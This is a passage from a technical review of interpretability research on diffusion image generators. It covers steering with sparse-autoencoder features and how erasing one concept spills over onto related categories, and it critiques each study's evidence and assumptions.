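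The earlier objection applies here too, because blurring any collection of pictures makes similar ones merge first. The tree in the corgi example needed no neural network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal steps of noise are not equal steps of abstraction, so step 150 has no psychological meaning of its own. They describe that step as consistent with the change of category that Sclocchi and colleagues found, but that change came halfway through the process, in a different model and with far more varied pictures.

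If the noise levels reflect a hierarchy of kinds, a corgi photo should come back as another breed of dog over some range of noise, before heavier noise turns it into a cat or a teapot. The forward-backward experiment on ImageNet could test this directly by counting the new categories at each noise level. The count would also have to include unrelated categories that look alike, such as lizards and fruit, to show whether the hierarchy groups categories by kind or by appearance.

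## Steering image generators through their features

The forward-backward experiment measured what noise does to a picture, not what happens inside the diffusion model. Researchers can test the model's features more directly by steering them one at a time. If the features form a hierarchy of parts, changing a "face" feature should alter the whole face, while changing an "eye" feature should alter only the eyes.

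### Editing the vector that describes a picture

Early edits with SAEs changed the generator's input and left the generator itself unchanged. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used an SAE to split CLIP's image vectors into features, edited those features, and passed the resulting vectors to Kandinsky, a diffusion model that turns such vectors back into pictures. The SAE, trained on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, had 163,840 features, but only about 35% ever fired.

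To edit a photograph, the software computes its CLIP vector $e$, encodes this as feature strengths $z$, and decodes the strengths into an approximation $\hat{e}$. The approximation missed 12% of the variance, and pictures generated from it looked worse, so the software stores the missing part, $e - \hat{e}$. It then changes the strength of one feature from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, decodes again, and adds the missing part back. If $d_i$ is the feature's direction, everything else cancels:

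$$e' = \hat{e} + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i + (e - \hat{e}) = e + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

The procedure in effect just moves the original vector along one direction. The SAE supplies only that direction and a measure of how far along it the photograph already lies.

In a test of 200 randomly chosen features on a standard template picture, a human judge found that 88% of the edits clearly showed the intended change. However, each edit set the feature to 7.5 times the highest strength it reached on any photograph, so the generator was working from vectors unlike those of any real image. The judge also assessed only whether the intended change appeared, not what else changed. Because the edits alter a vector that represents the whole image, they can't target one part of the picture, and Kandinsky redraws all of it.

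### Blocks for composition, detail and style

Surkov and colleagues moved the edit inside the denoising network. They studied SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid, enlarges it again, and has skip connections that carry information straight across from the shrinking side to the enlarging side. Eleven of its blocks read the prompt, and each of them adds an update $\Delta_{ij}$ to the vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. The researchers trained SAEs with 5,120 features on the updates of four blocks. To edit a picture, they add a feature's direction $f$ to the update:

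$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength at each position. It is zero outside an area that the user paints, so this edit does have a location.

Many diffusion models complicate the edit because they run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the outputs. If $c$ is the output with the prompt and $u$ the output without it, the model uses $u + w(c - u)$, often with $w = 7.5$. Adding $\delta$ to both outputs shifts the result by $\delta$, while adding it to $c$ and subtracting it from $u$ shifts the result by $(2w - 1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ when $w = 7.5$. Surkov and colleagues used the second method for SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives, after finding that features added to both runs inhibited each other.

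Painting with features by hand suggested that the blocks have different roles. One on the shrinking side sets the composition. On the enlarging side, the first block adds details and the second adds colour, texture and style. The fourth block, at the narrowest point, had little visible effect. Features in the detail block worked well only where they suited their surroundings, much like the church GAN's door units, which needed a wall.

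To measure this, the researchers generated 296 pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They then transferred features from one picture's run to the other's. To choose features for turning the pig into a bunny, they compared each feature's share of the total activation inside the two animals:

$$\gamma = \frac{s_{\text{bunny}}}{\sum s_{\text{bunny}}} - \frac{s_{\text{pig}}}{\sum s_{\text{pig}}}$$

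Suppose "long ears" has strength 2 out of a total of 40 in the bunny and is absent from the pig. Its score is 0.05, so it is a good candidate for transfer. If "big eyes" has strength 4 out of 40 in the bunny and 5 out of 50 in the pig, its score is 0 and it stays as it is.

In eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than single units did for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. Copying the block's whole update inside the outlined object, without any SAE, was also highly effective, so a good edit is not by itself evidence that the SAE has found the right units of meaning.

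The selected features for colour, material, background and style came mostly from the style block, and those for the other edits came mostly from the detail block. Few came from the composition block, although it had strong effects when people painted with it. One likely reason is that both pictures in a pair start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions barely differ and the features that control composition score low.

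### When an edit changes layout and when it changes style

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, but most diffusion models take many, and the same edit can have different effects at different steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects it overlapped in 40,000 generated images, then used the labels to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear.

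Features from the middle of the network predicted the rough layout during the first step, before the network had finished its first pass and while its output still showed nothing recognisable. The predicted regions matched the final objects only crudely, with an average IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. Accuracy levelled off by the middle step. At the last step, the region predicted for a church left out its doors and windows, presumably because they had features of their own. If so, a feature for a whole object can fail to activate on the object's parts, as happens with a parent feature in absorption.

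The researchers then edited features at different stages. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and to give the whole picture a cartoon, beach or painted look.

| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works, at high strength | Changes the layout but doesn't add the style |
| Middle | Fails, with some distortion | Works, and the layout stays |
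| Final | Changes minor details | Changes minor textures |

In one middle-stage attempt to move the book to the top left, the book didn't move, but a teacup already there turned into a book. The locations of objects were fixed by then, but the identity of at least this one could still change.

These results come from example pictures, without success rates, and the comparison between stages isn't entirely even. The researchers chose the style features at the middle stage, then looked for features with similar labels at the other stages. But the labels are lists of objects, which are a poor guide to a cartoon look, so the early edits may have failed because they used the wrong features. The final stage also covers half as much of the denoising process as each of the others, which gives its edits less time to take effect.

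The layout edit is also harsher than switching a feature off. It is meant to set the "dog" features to zero outside the chosen quarter, but it subtracts a multiple of their directions that doesn't depend on how active "dog" was at each position. Where "dog" was already absent, this pushes the activations below zero along its direction, though the SAE's own features can never be negative. Tinaz and colleagues needed high strengths to get consistent results, and suspect that the skip connections carry information around the edit.

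Separate SAEs for each step can't follow one feature through time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a single SAE on sequences of six steps from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first removed whatever a linear formula could predict from the previous step:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a signal enters at the second step with strength 10 and keeps 90% of its strength at each later step. The activations are 0, 10, 9, 8.1, and an ordinary SAE has to describe all of them. With $W = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, the residuals are 0, 10, 0, 0, which show when the signal entered. With this method, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequences.

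The researchers checked the timing by switching the prompt partway through generation, such as from "cat" to "tiger". In 60% of cases, the five features that changed most showed when the switch happened, compared with 25% for guessing. But better timing did not clearly improve steering. When they compared edits that distorted the picture equally, most differences between SAE types were within the margin of error.

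### Which layers distinguish breeds

If generators organise categories from broad to narrow, some layers should distinguish a dog from a ship while others distinguish one breed from another. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram looked for this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by giving it real photographs with a little noise added and an empty prompt. They trained SAEs on several layers and measured how much the category labels varied among the ten pictures that activated each feature most. A score of 0 means all ten have the same label.

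| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| First enlarging block | 9.90 | 15.65 |
| Second enlarging block | 8.59 | 21.33 |
| Third enlarging block | 9.67 | 25.61 |

The bottleneck best separates the broad categories in Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, while the second enlarging block is best for breeds. Kim and colleagues conclude that features go from coarse to fine and back to coarse through these layers, ending with textures such as grass.

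The scores for breeds are weak evidence for this. The measure appears to be the standard deviation of the categories' index numbers, which are arbitrary. With 37 breeds, ten pictures chosen at random would score about 10, so even the best layer's score is close to chance. A layer with one feature that responds to a single breed for every six that have no preference would average 8.6.

Kim and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the same layers, with more convincing results. Accuracy on breeds rose from 70.0% with the bottleneck to 88.6% with the second enlarging block, while the difference on Caltech-101 was much smaller. Breeds were easiest to tell apart in nearly clean pictures, whereas moderate noise helped with the broader categories. This fits the idea that noise erases narrow distinctions first, although noise would also erase the fine visual detail that separates breeds. In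 a diffusion transformer, which has no U-Net, a middle block was best for breeds. The researchers did not edit any of these features, so their results show where the information is available, but not whether the generator uses it to draw a particular breed.

### Building a cat head from many features

Adding a cat to a picture usually takes more than one feature. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a painting tool on SDXL Turbo's composition block and described it in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. The tool's SAE has 10,240 features, including several for cats' eyes, close-ups of cats' faces and the fur around them, but apparently none for a whole cat head.

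The tool therefore groups features separately for each picture. It arranges the activations in a table $V$ with 256 rows, one for each position in a 16×16 grid, and 10,240 columns. It then approximates $V$ as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers, a method called non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$V \approx PQ$$

$P$ gives the strength of each group at each position, and $Q$ gives the mix of features in each group. Three to eight groups usually give the most intuitive division. If the "cat head" group contains "cat eyes" at 2 and "face fur" at 5, painting the group on a square at strength 0.8 adds 1.6 of "cat eyes" and 4 of "face fur" there. Dragging the head across the canvas changes $P$, while making it furrier changes $Q$.

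When Goodfire painted with the full mix of features, the result was a cat head, but painting with only the strongest feature produced an odd creature. The features therefore produce the cat head together, and no single feature represents it. The tool computes new groups for every picture from features that are active in the same places, so the group isn't a parent concept in the network. A horse and its rider could be grouped in the same way.

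Some single features are surprisingly specific for a block that is supposed to determine composition, such as those for the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Others represent actions and adapt to their subject. A feature for hands on a distressed face makes a monkey raise its paws to its face, without giving it human hands. This is some of the best evidence that a generator's features combine, though it consists of selected examples.

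### A proof that the hierarchy is the true one

The groups and trees recovered so far depend on the method that produces them. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, ask when a recovered hierarchy must be the true one. In their theory, a bicycle arises from a suitable arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars, so the whole is an effect of its components. Causal minimality is the principle that, among all the causal models that explain the data, the true one is the simplest. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, each learned concept $\hat{z}_i$ matches exactly one true concept:

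$$\hat{z}_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$$

The order $\pi$ may differ, and so may the scale, since $h_i$ can be any invertible function. But the learned concept can't be a mixture of two true ones. The main assumptions are these:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | The picture contains enough information to recover the concepts at every level |
| Smoothness | The probabilities of the components vary smoothly |
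| Sufficient variability | A whole with $n$ components takes at least $n + 1$ values that affect those components in different ways |
| Sparse connections | For every component, some set of wholes has that component in common and no other |

The learned model must also reproduce the distribution of pictures exactly, and must give each whole no more components than it really has.

The last assumption in the table expresses minimality. Suppose a cat's face consists of eyes and whiskers, and a human face of eyes and eyebrows. The two faces share only the eyes, so the eyes satisfy the assumption. Whiskers satisfy it only if something else has whiskers but no eyes. Kong and colleagues give the example of a knight and a horse, which a model would learn as one concept if they always appeared together.

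Nobody can check these conditions for photographs, because nobody has a list of the true concepts. The theorem also requires few connections between concepts, which the researchers approximate by using SAEs that limit how many features are active at once. They trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels, treated the noisiest level as the top of the hierarchy, and linked the features with a standard causal discovery algorithm. The resulting graph was dense when sparsity was weak and too bare when it was strong, so its shape depends partly on a setting the researchers chose.

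Their edits come closest to a direct test of the part-of relation. A "full face" feature from the noisiest level altered a cat's entire face and fur pattern. An "eye" feature from a lower level changed only the shape and colour of the eyes. They also made a version of a drink without ice by raising a feature for the whole cup and lowering another for the ice cubes.

To test the pattern more widely, they switched off the most active feature at each noise level in pictures generated from 10,000 prompts. They measured the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones.

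| Denoising step (higher is noisier) | Share of the picture the top feature covers | Change when switched off (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 |

Early features have wider effects, but this may be due to timing. A change at step 899 has almost the whole of generation to spread, while a change at step 100 has little time left. Between steps 500 and 100, the area covered hardly shrinks, yet the effect falls to a tenth. Switching off random directions of the same size at each step would show how much of the pattern comes from timing alone. Timing also complicates the comparison of the face with the eyes, because those features belong to different noise levels.

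### How much else changes

In September 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test of selectivity in *D-Scope*, trying 1,000 edits on diffusion transformers, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. They edited one feature at a time, only at the positions of the target object, and measured the effects inside and outside that object separately.

The researchers chose the feature from a text description. SigLIP 2, which compares pictures with text as CLIP does, summarised the image patches that activated each feature most. Searching for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses in general, so they also searched with the difference between the vectors for "red dress" and "dress". On SANA-Sprint, one of the generators, this raised the average gain from 21.8 to 30.6, where gain is how much closer the edited region moved to the description, multiplied by 1,000.

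The table compares the best single features with two alternatives. One generates a new picture from a prompt that includes the change. The other uses no SAE and adds the difference between the activations for the original and new prompts. The table gives the change outside the object as LPIPS multiplied by 1,000.

| | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change outside | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Nitro-1-PixArt: change outside |
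|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 |
| Difference in activations | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 |
| Best single SAE feature | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | 54 |

Steering with a single feature achieves 86% of the gain from the full difference on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. This is far more selective than using a new prompt, but not clearly more selective than using the full difference. On SANA-Sprint, it has less of the intended effect inside the object and changes more outside it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because they select a feature by what activates it, but its side effects depend on how its direction affects later computation.

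The scores for SAE features may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, and they picked the strength that gave the highest gain for each picture. Picking the strength this way can also increase the damage elsewhere in the picture. In one example, doubling the strength of a "red" feature did not improve the dress but nearly doubled the change around it.

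Edits can have side effects even when the concepts are chosen in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) gave each labelled concept its own block of numbers in a code representing Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompts, but editing one concept still changed other parts of the image.

Much of the selectivity in *D-Scope* comes from the object's outline, which confines the edit to the dress regardless of what the feature represents. Inside the outline, the test rewards redness and doesn't penalize other changes, so a feature that also shortened the sleeves could score just as well.

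## Erasing one category from an image generator: what happens to its relatives

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, usually by retraining, so that it stops producing a chosen category, whereas steering a feature changes only one picture. Developers use erasure for copyright, privacy and safety, but it also tests how a generator stores categories. If the generator stored each category separately, removing "corgi" would not affect "beagle". If related categories share features, the damage to other categories should show which ones the model represents as related.

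### Training a prompt to mean something else

Many methods teach the model to respond to the target as if it were a substitute. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the training objective roughly as

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2.$$

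Here $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ is the original model's estimate of the noise in an unfinished picture, given the prompt $c$, and $\theta'$ is the retrained weights. Suppose the target $c_e$ is "English springer", a breed of spaniel, and the substitute $c_t$ is an empty prompt. The first term trains the new model to respond to "English springer" as the original model responded to an empty prompt. The second term keeps the response to a neutral prompt, $c_n$, unchanged.

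The objective includes no other dog breed, so images of other breeds get worse only because their prompts pass through the same weights. Suppose a linear toy model has prompt vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the springer, (1, 0, 0) for the Clumber spaniel and (0, 0, 1) for a garbage truck. A training step that shifts the springer's output by 1 shifts the Clumber's by 0.8, the dot product of their vectors, and the truck's by 0.

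### Twenty-five categories, erased one at a time

Bui and colleagues measured this spillover with NetFive, a set of 25 ImageNet categories in five groups: dogs, vehicles, wind instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one category from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and counted how often a classifier had the right category among its five best guesses. If $G_0(c_j)$ is this share for category $c_j$ before the erasure and $G_{c_e}(c_j)$ the share afterwards, the damage is

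$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j).$$

The resulting matrix is mostly empty. Erasing the English springer badly damaged the model's images of other dogs but had little effect on most other categories. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church's bells), which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time. Images of these two got worse whatever the researchers erased, including "Taylor Swift".

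The matrix is also asymmetric. As an invented example, suppose the original model draws springer spaniels correctly 98% of the time and Clumber spaniels 94%. Erasing the springer might lower the Clumber's accuracy to 50%, a loss of 44 points, while erasing the Clumber lowers the springer's only to 85%, a loss of 13. The linear toy model gives the same shift of 0.8 in both directions, so similarity alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the model draws one breed less robustly, so the same shift does more damage, with the oboe as an extreme case.

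Erasing a category does more damage to closely related categories, but NetFive can't show whether this is because they are similar kinds of things or because they look alike, since its groups were made up of lookalikes. Bui and colleagues picked each group's members from the categories that a classifier often listed among its ten best guesses for pictures of the group's first member. For example, "Clumber spaniel" was among the ten best guesses for 315 of 500 springer pictures.

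In a larger test from the same study, the researchers erased all 25 categories at once and tested other categories that the model was supposed to keep. The table compares ESD, a widely used method that uses a fixed substitute, with their own method, which searches for a suitable one for each target.

| Categories to keep | Original | ESD | Searched substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua, Tibetan mastiff, red fox, white wolf, hyena | 100% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
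| Organ, grand piano, guitar, drum, cello | 98.8% | 33.4% | 80.4% |
| Mobile phone, laptop, television, desktop computer, iPod | 92.0% | 21.6% | 69.6% |
| Furniture | 96.8% | 64.6% | 83.0% |

If damage followed appearance, the first row should be the worst, because a wolf looks much like a border collie, while a grand piano looks nothing like a French horn. Instruments are related by kind, but they also appear together in orchestras and captions, so this isn't clean evidence that the network stores a category of instruments. The loss for furniture shows that damage spreads beyond close relatives when there are many targets.

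### Siblings, sub-kinds and companions

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) sorted the relatives by type in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts, including lookalikes, such as cat and tiger, and familiar pairs, such as lock and key. A third group, called "subset-superset", mostly contains siblings, such as goldfish and guppy, rather than broader and narrower concepts. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check what the pictures showed.

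Accuracy on the lookalikes fell from 85% to about 65% with four of the methods. With the fifth, UCE, it fell only to 83%, but 42% of the targets remained recognisable. In the sibling group, accuracy fell from 92% to 67% with a method called MACE and to 37% with another, Receler. When the researchers erased "lock", accuracy on keys fell from 98% to between 30% and 83%. Being mentioned or photographed together seems to be enough for the erasure of one object to affect another, since a key is not a kind of lock, a part of one or a lookalike. Accuracy on the unrelated controls, houses and hot-air balloons, stayed at 100% after the researchers erased cats, goats or seals.

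EraseBench puts the concepts that are actually narrower than the target, such as "tabby" for "cat" and "Nubian goat" for "goat", in a list that it treats as paraphrases of the target.

| Method | Tabby, after erasing "cat" | Tiger, after erasing "cat" | Nubian goat, after erasing "goat" | Sheep, after erasing "goat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| ESD | 38% | 94% | 40% | 69% |
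| UCE | 56% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| Receler | 5% | 27% | 1% | 28% |
| MACE | 18% | 86% | 27% | 74% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 99% | 33% | 95% |

Erasing a category nearly always harms its subtypes more than its relatives outside the category, as it should if the erasure works. The exception is UCE, which harms sheep more than Nubian goats when it erases goats.

Erasing a broad category often leaves its members intact. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased 11 broad categories, such as "vehicle" and "furniture", and then requested pictures of their members. Before the erasure, 96% of the pictures of cars, buses and other vehicles counted as vehicles. Afterwards, 92% to 95% did, depending on the erasure method. For seven of the 11 categories, the share stayed above 80% with all six methods. The clearest exceptions were kitchen items and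 small indoor objects, where it fell to around 60%.

The generator still draws cars after "vehicle" is erased, so its response to the word "car" doesn't depend on its response to the word "vehicle". It could still draw a car by adding something to a shared internal "vehicle" feature. Removing that feature should ruin the car, but these methods train the model on the word "vehicle", which a prompt for a car needn't contain, so they may have left the feature untouched.

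In the same study, erasing "cup" with each of four methods cut accuracy from 92% to 8–10% for cups and from 91% to 41–47% for "wine glass". EraseBench also erased "cup" but tested saucers. Two of the methods appear in both studies.

| Method | Wine glass, before and after | Saucer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 91% → 47% | 87% → 80% |
| MACE | 91% → 43% | 87% → 74% |

The comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Still, the wine glass, another drinking vessel, lost far more than the saucer, which appears beside cups but has a different shape and use. More generally, Saha and colleagues found that damage to a concept grew with the similarity between its CLIP text vector and that of the erased concept. But damage also reached unrelated concepts, and average accuracy across everything the model was supposed to keep fell from 92% to 67% at best. Their prompts often included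 colours, sizes and materials, as in "a small red wooden car", which may make the loss easier to detect than it would be with a plain request for a house.

### How much two categories overlap

In September 2026, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argued that some of this damage is unavoidable. They describe a concept as a region of activation space. For "horse", the region $R_u$ contains the activations, at one layer and one denoising step, of every prompt that makes the model draw a horse. They enlarge each region by a distance $\rho$ in all directions and define the overlap as the share of the target's enlarged region that other concepts also cover:

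$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}.$$

Computing such volumes is infeasible in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers estimate the overlap from samples. They put each concept into the same 50 prompt templates and record one activation vector per prompt, halfway through generation, from a prompt-reading layer in the middle of the network. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between pairs of target samples. The estimated overlap is the share of target samples that have at least one sample from a neighbouring concept within $\rho$. For example, if eight of ten horse samples have a sample of a pony, donkey or other neighbour that close, the estimated overlap is 0.8.

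The first two columns of numbers below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second shows how much of the original accuracy on neighbouring concepts remained after erasure with STEREO, the most damaging of the 13 methods tested. The last column shows how many neighbours belong to the erased category.

| Erased | Overlap | Neighbour accuracy kept | Neighbours inside the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 5 of 5 |
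| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 4 of 5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 1 of 5 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 0 of 6 |

Neighbours that overlap more with the erased concept are damaged more, but the last column gives exactly the same ranking. Part of what looks like collateral damage is successful erasure. The dog's "neighbours" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and a model that has forgotten dogs ought to fail on all of them. The castle's neighbours, by contrast, are other buildings, such as palaces and cathedrals.

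Mares alone cover 0.78 of the horse samples, while donkeys cover 0.41, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. The overlap with animals that aren't horses must therefore be between 0.41 and the total of 0.81. That is still substantial, so sub-kinds such as mares don't account for all of the overlap.

The values also depend on when and where the researchers measure them. The castle's overlap falls from 0.77 at step 10 of 50 to 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, while the animals' overlap barely changes. Perhaps images of a castle and a palace begin with much the same layout and start to differ as their details form.

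### From overlap to a minimum amount of damage

In the theorem, an erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt produces the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. The damage $\gamma$ is the average distance the erasure moves the activations of all other concepts. The main assumption is that generation changes smoothly, meaning that if an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the picture shows the concept changes by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$.

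Before the erasure, prompts in the target's region produce the target with certainty, in this idealised account. Afterwards they do so with probability $\varepsilon$ at most. Their activations must therefore have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of that region, so the argument passes the same fraction of the movement on to them:

$$\gamma \geq \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

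If $\kappa$ is above zero, erasure and preservation can't both be perfect. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, target activations must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The minimum average damage is then 4.9 for dogs and 1.5 for castles.

The proof is weakest in its step from the target concept to all the others. Suppose the model knows 64 other concepts and five of them overlap completely with "dog". Moving the whole dog region disturbs those five, which is 8% of the other concepts, not 89%. Reaching the higher figure requires a further, strong regularity assumption. The proof also assumes that an edit treats prompts with similar activations alike. An edit earlier in the network could in principle distinguish "donkey" from "horse" by the words, even if the two later produce nearly the same activations. The theorem explains why damage is likely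 when regions overlap, but it doesn't rule out a more selective method.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

Averaged over the five targets, none of the 13 methods erased more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the accuracy on neighbours. TRUST, which was designed to protect other concepts, came close, erasing 94% of the target and keeping 76% of neighbour accuracy. UCE kept 89% of neighbour accuracy but erased only 81% of the target, while STEREO erased nearly all of the target but kept only 18% of neighbour accuracy. Every method harmed neighbours more than it harmed unrelated controls.

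The researchers also measured distances in activation space, because the theorem is about those distances. Erasing "castle" with STEREO moved its neighbours' activations by 76, while erasing each of the four animals moved theirs by 233 to 257. The rank correlation between movement and overlap is 0.90, but the two were measured in different layers. With overlap values from the layer where movement was measured, the correlation falls to 0.60. In that layer, the castle's overlap (0.39) is slightly higher than the cat's (0.36), even though erasing "cat" moved its neighbours three times as far. With only five targets, neither correlation is strong evidence for the formula.

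Five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) had overlaps between those of castle and cat, ranging from 0.37 to 0.83. Neighbour accuracy, averaged over four methods, fell steadily as overlap rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Overlap seems to predict the direction of the damage better than its size.

### Text encoder, substitute or training method

The damage may begin in the text encoder, before the image network does any work. If the encoder gives "cup" and "wine glass" similar vectors, an edit to one prompt will affect the other regardless of how the generator stores the objects. Wang and colleagues found overlapping regions for nine of ten concepts in the CLIP text vectors of SDXL. In FLUX, a newer generator that uses the T5 text encoder, none of the five targets overlapped measurably in the text vectors. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX still cut accuracy on neighbouring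 concepts to between 36% and 41%, while accuracy on controls stayed above 95%. The damage can therefore occur without measurable overlap in the text encoder. Overlap could still cause much of the damage in the Stable Diffusion models, which most of these experiments used, but the researchers don't treat the comparison as a causal test.

The choice of substitute affects how much erasing a concept damages its relatives. Bui and colleagues erased the same targets with seven different substitutes. A synonym did the least harm, but mainly because it barely erased the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as an empty prompt. The best choice in all five groups was a sibling, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer". Replacing the springer with its parent, "dog", still hurt other breeds. This is mild evidence against a model organised as a tree, where folding a child back into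 its parent might be expected to do the least damage. A simpler explanation is that two spaniel breeds look more alike than a spaniel and a typical dog, so swapping one for the other requires a smaller change to the weights. Damage stayed mostly within the group whatever the substitute.

The erasure method makes the largest difference to the measured damage. After the erasure of "goat", the model drew sheep correctly 95% of the time with AdvUnlearn and 28% with Receler, although both started from the same generator. When Bui and colleagues erased 25 categories with UCE, almost none of the model's images remained recognisable, including those of birds and fruit. A single damage score is therefore weak evidence of how the original model stored its categories. Relatives tend to be damaged more than unrelated concepts, and this is better evidence because it recurs across methods and generators.

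### Erasing a whole family at once

Erasing specific concepts can also damage the broader category they belong to. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which Stable Diffusion draws "person" worse and worse as more celebrities are erased. The paper's method tries to prevent this by organising the targets into a two-level tree. A language model puts jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and celebrities under "person". Each group shares one set of trainable weights, which weakens the link between the targets' names and the parts of the picture that show them.

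To protect the parent, the method adds a correction to the original weights $W$:

$$o = Wh + ABh.$$

Here $h$ is the input to a layer and $o$ is its output. Training changes only $A$. The researchers fix $B$ in advance so that it removes the directions that represent the parent. Suppose "bird" is (1, 0), "jay" is (1, 0.5), and $B$ keeps only the second number. Then $Bh$ is 0 for "bird" and 0.5 for "jay", so training can change the output for "jay" by any amount without affecting the output for "bird". This is the same idea as storing a child as its parent plus a difference, which researchers had tested on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet categories.

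Tu and colleagues report a better balance between erasing the targets and preserving other pictures than earlier methods. If so, the inputs for "jay" have a large enough component outside the directions for "bird" to allow a separate edit. But the language model supplied the tree and the method built in protection for the parent, so the result doesn't show that the generator had a bird category with jays beneath it. The method also protects only the parent, so erasing the jay would change a sparrow at (1, 0.4) even if sparrows weren't a target.

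Sharing weights might help even if the group members are unrelated. A fair control would test a group of unrelated targets, such as a jay, a truck and a celebrity. Amara and colleagues ran a similar test with existing methods. When they erased a concept together with its sub-kinds and synonyms, pictures of similar concepts scored 78.3% on a measure of freedom from visual flaws. Erasing it together with unrelated concepts gave 71.4%, about the same as erasing it alone (71.9%). Related targets therefore seem easier to remove together, at least as measured by the quality of pictures of similar concepts.
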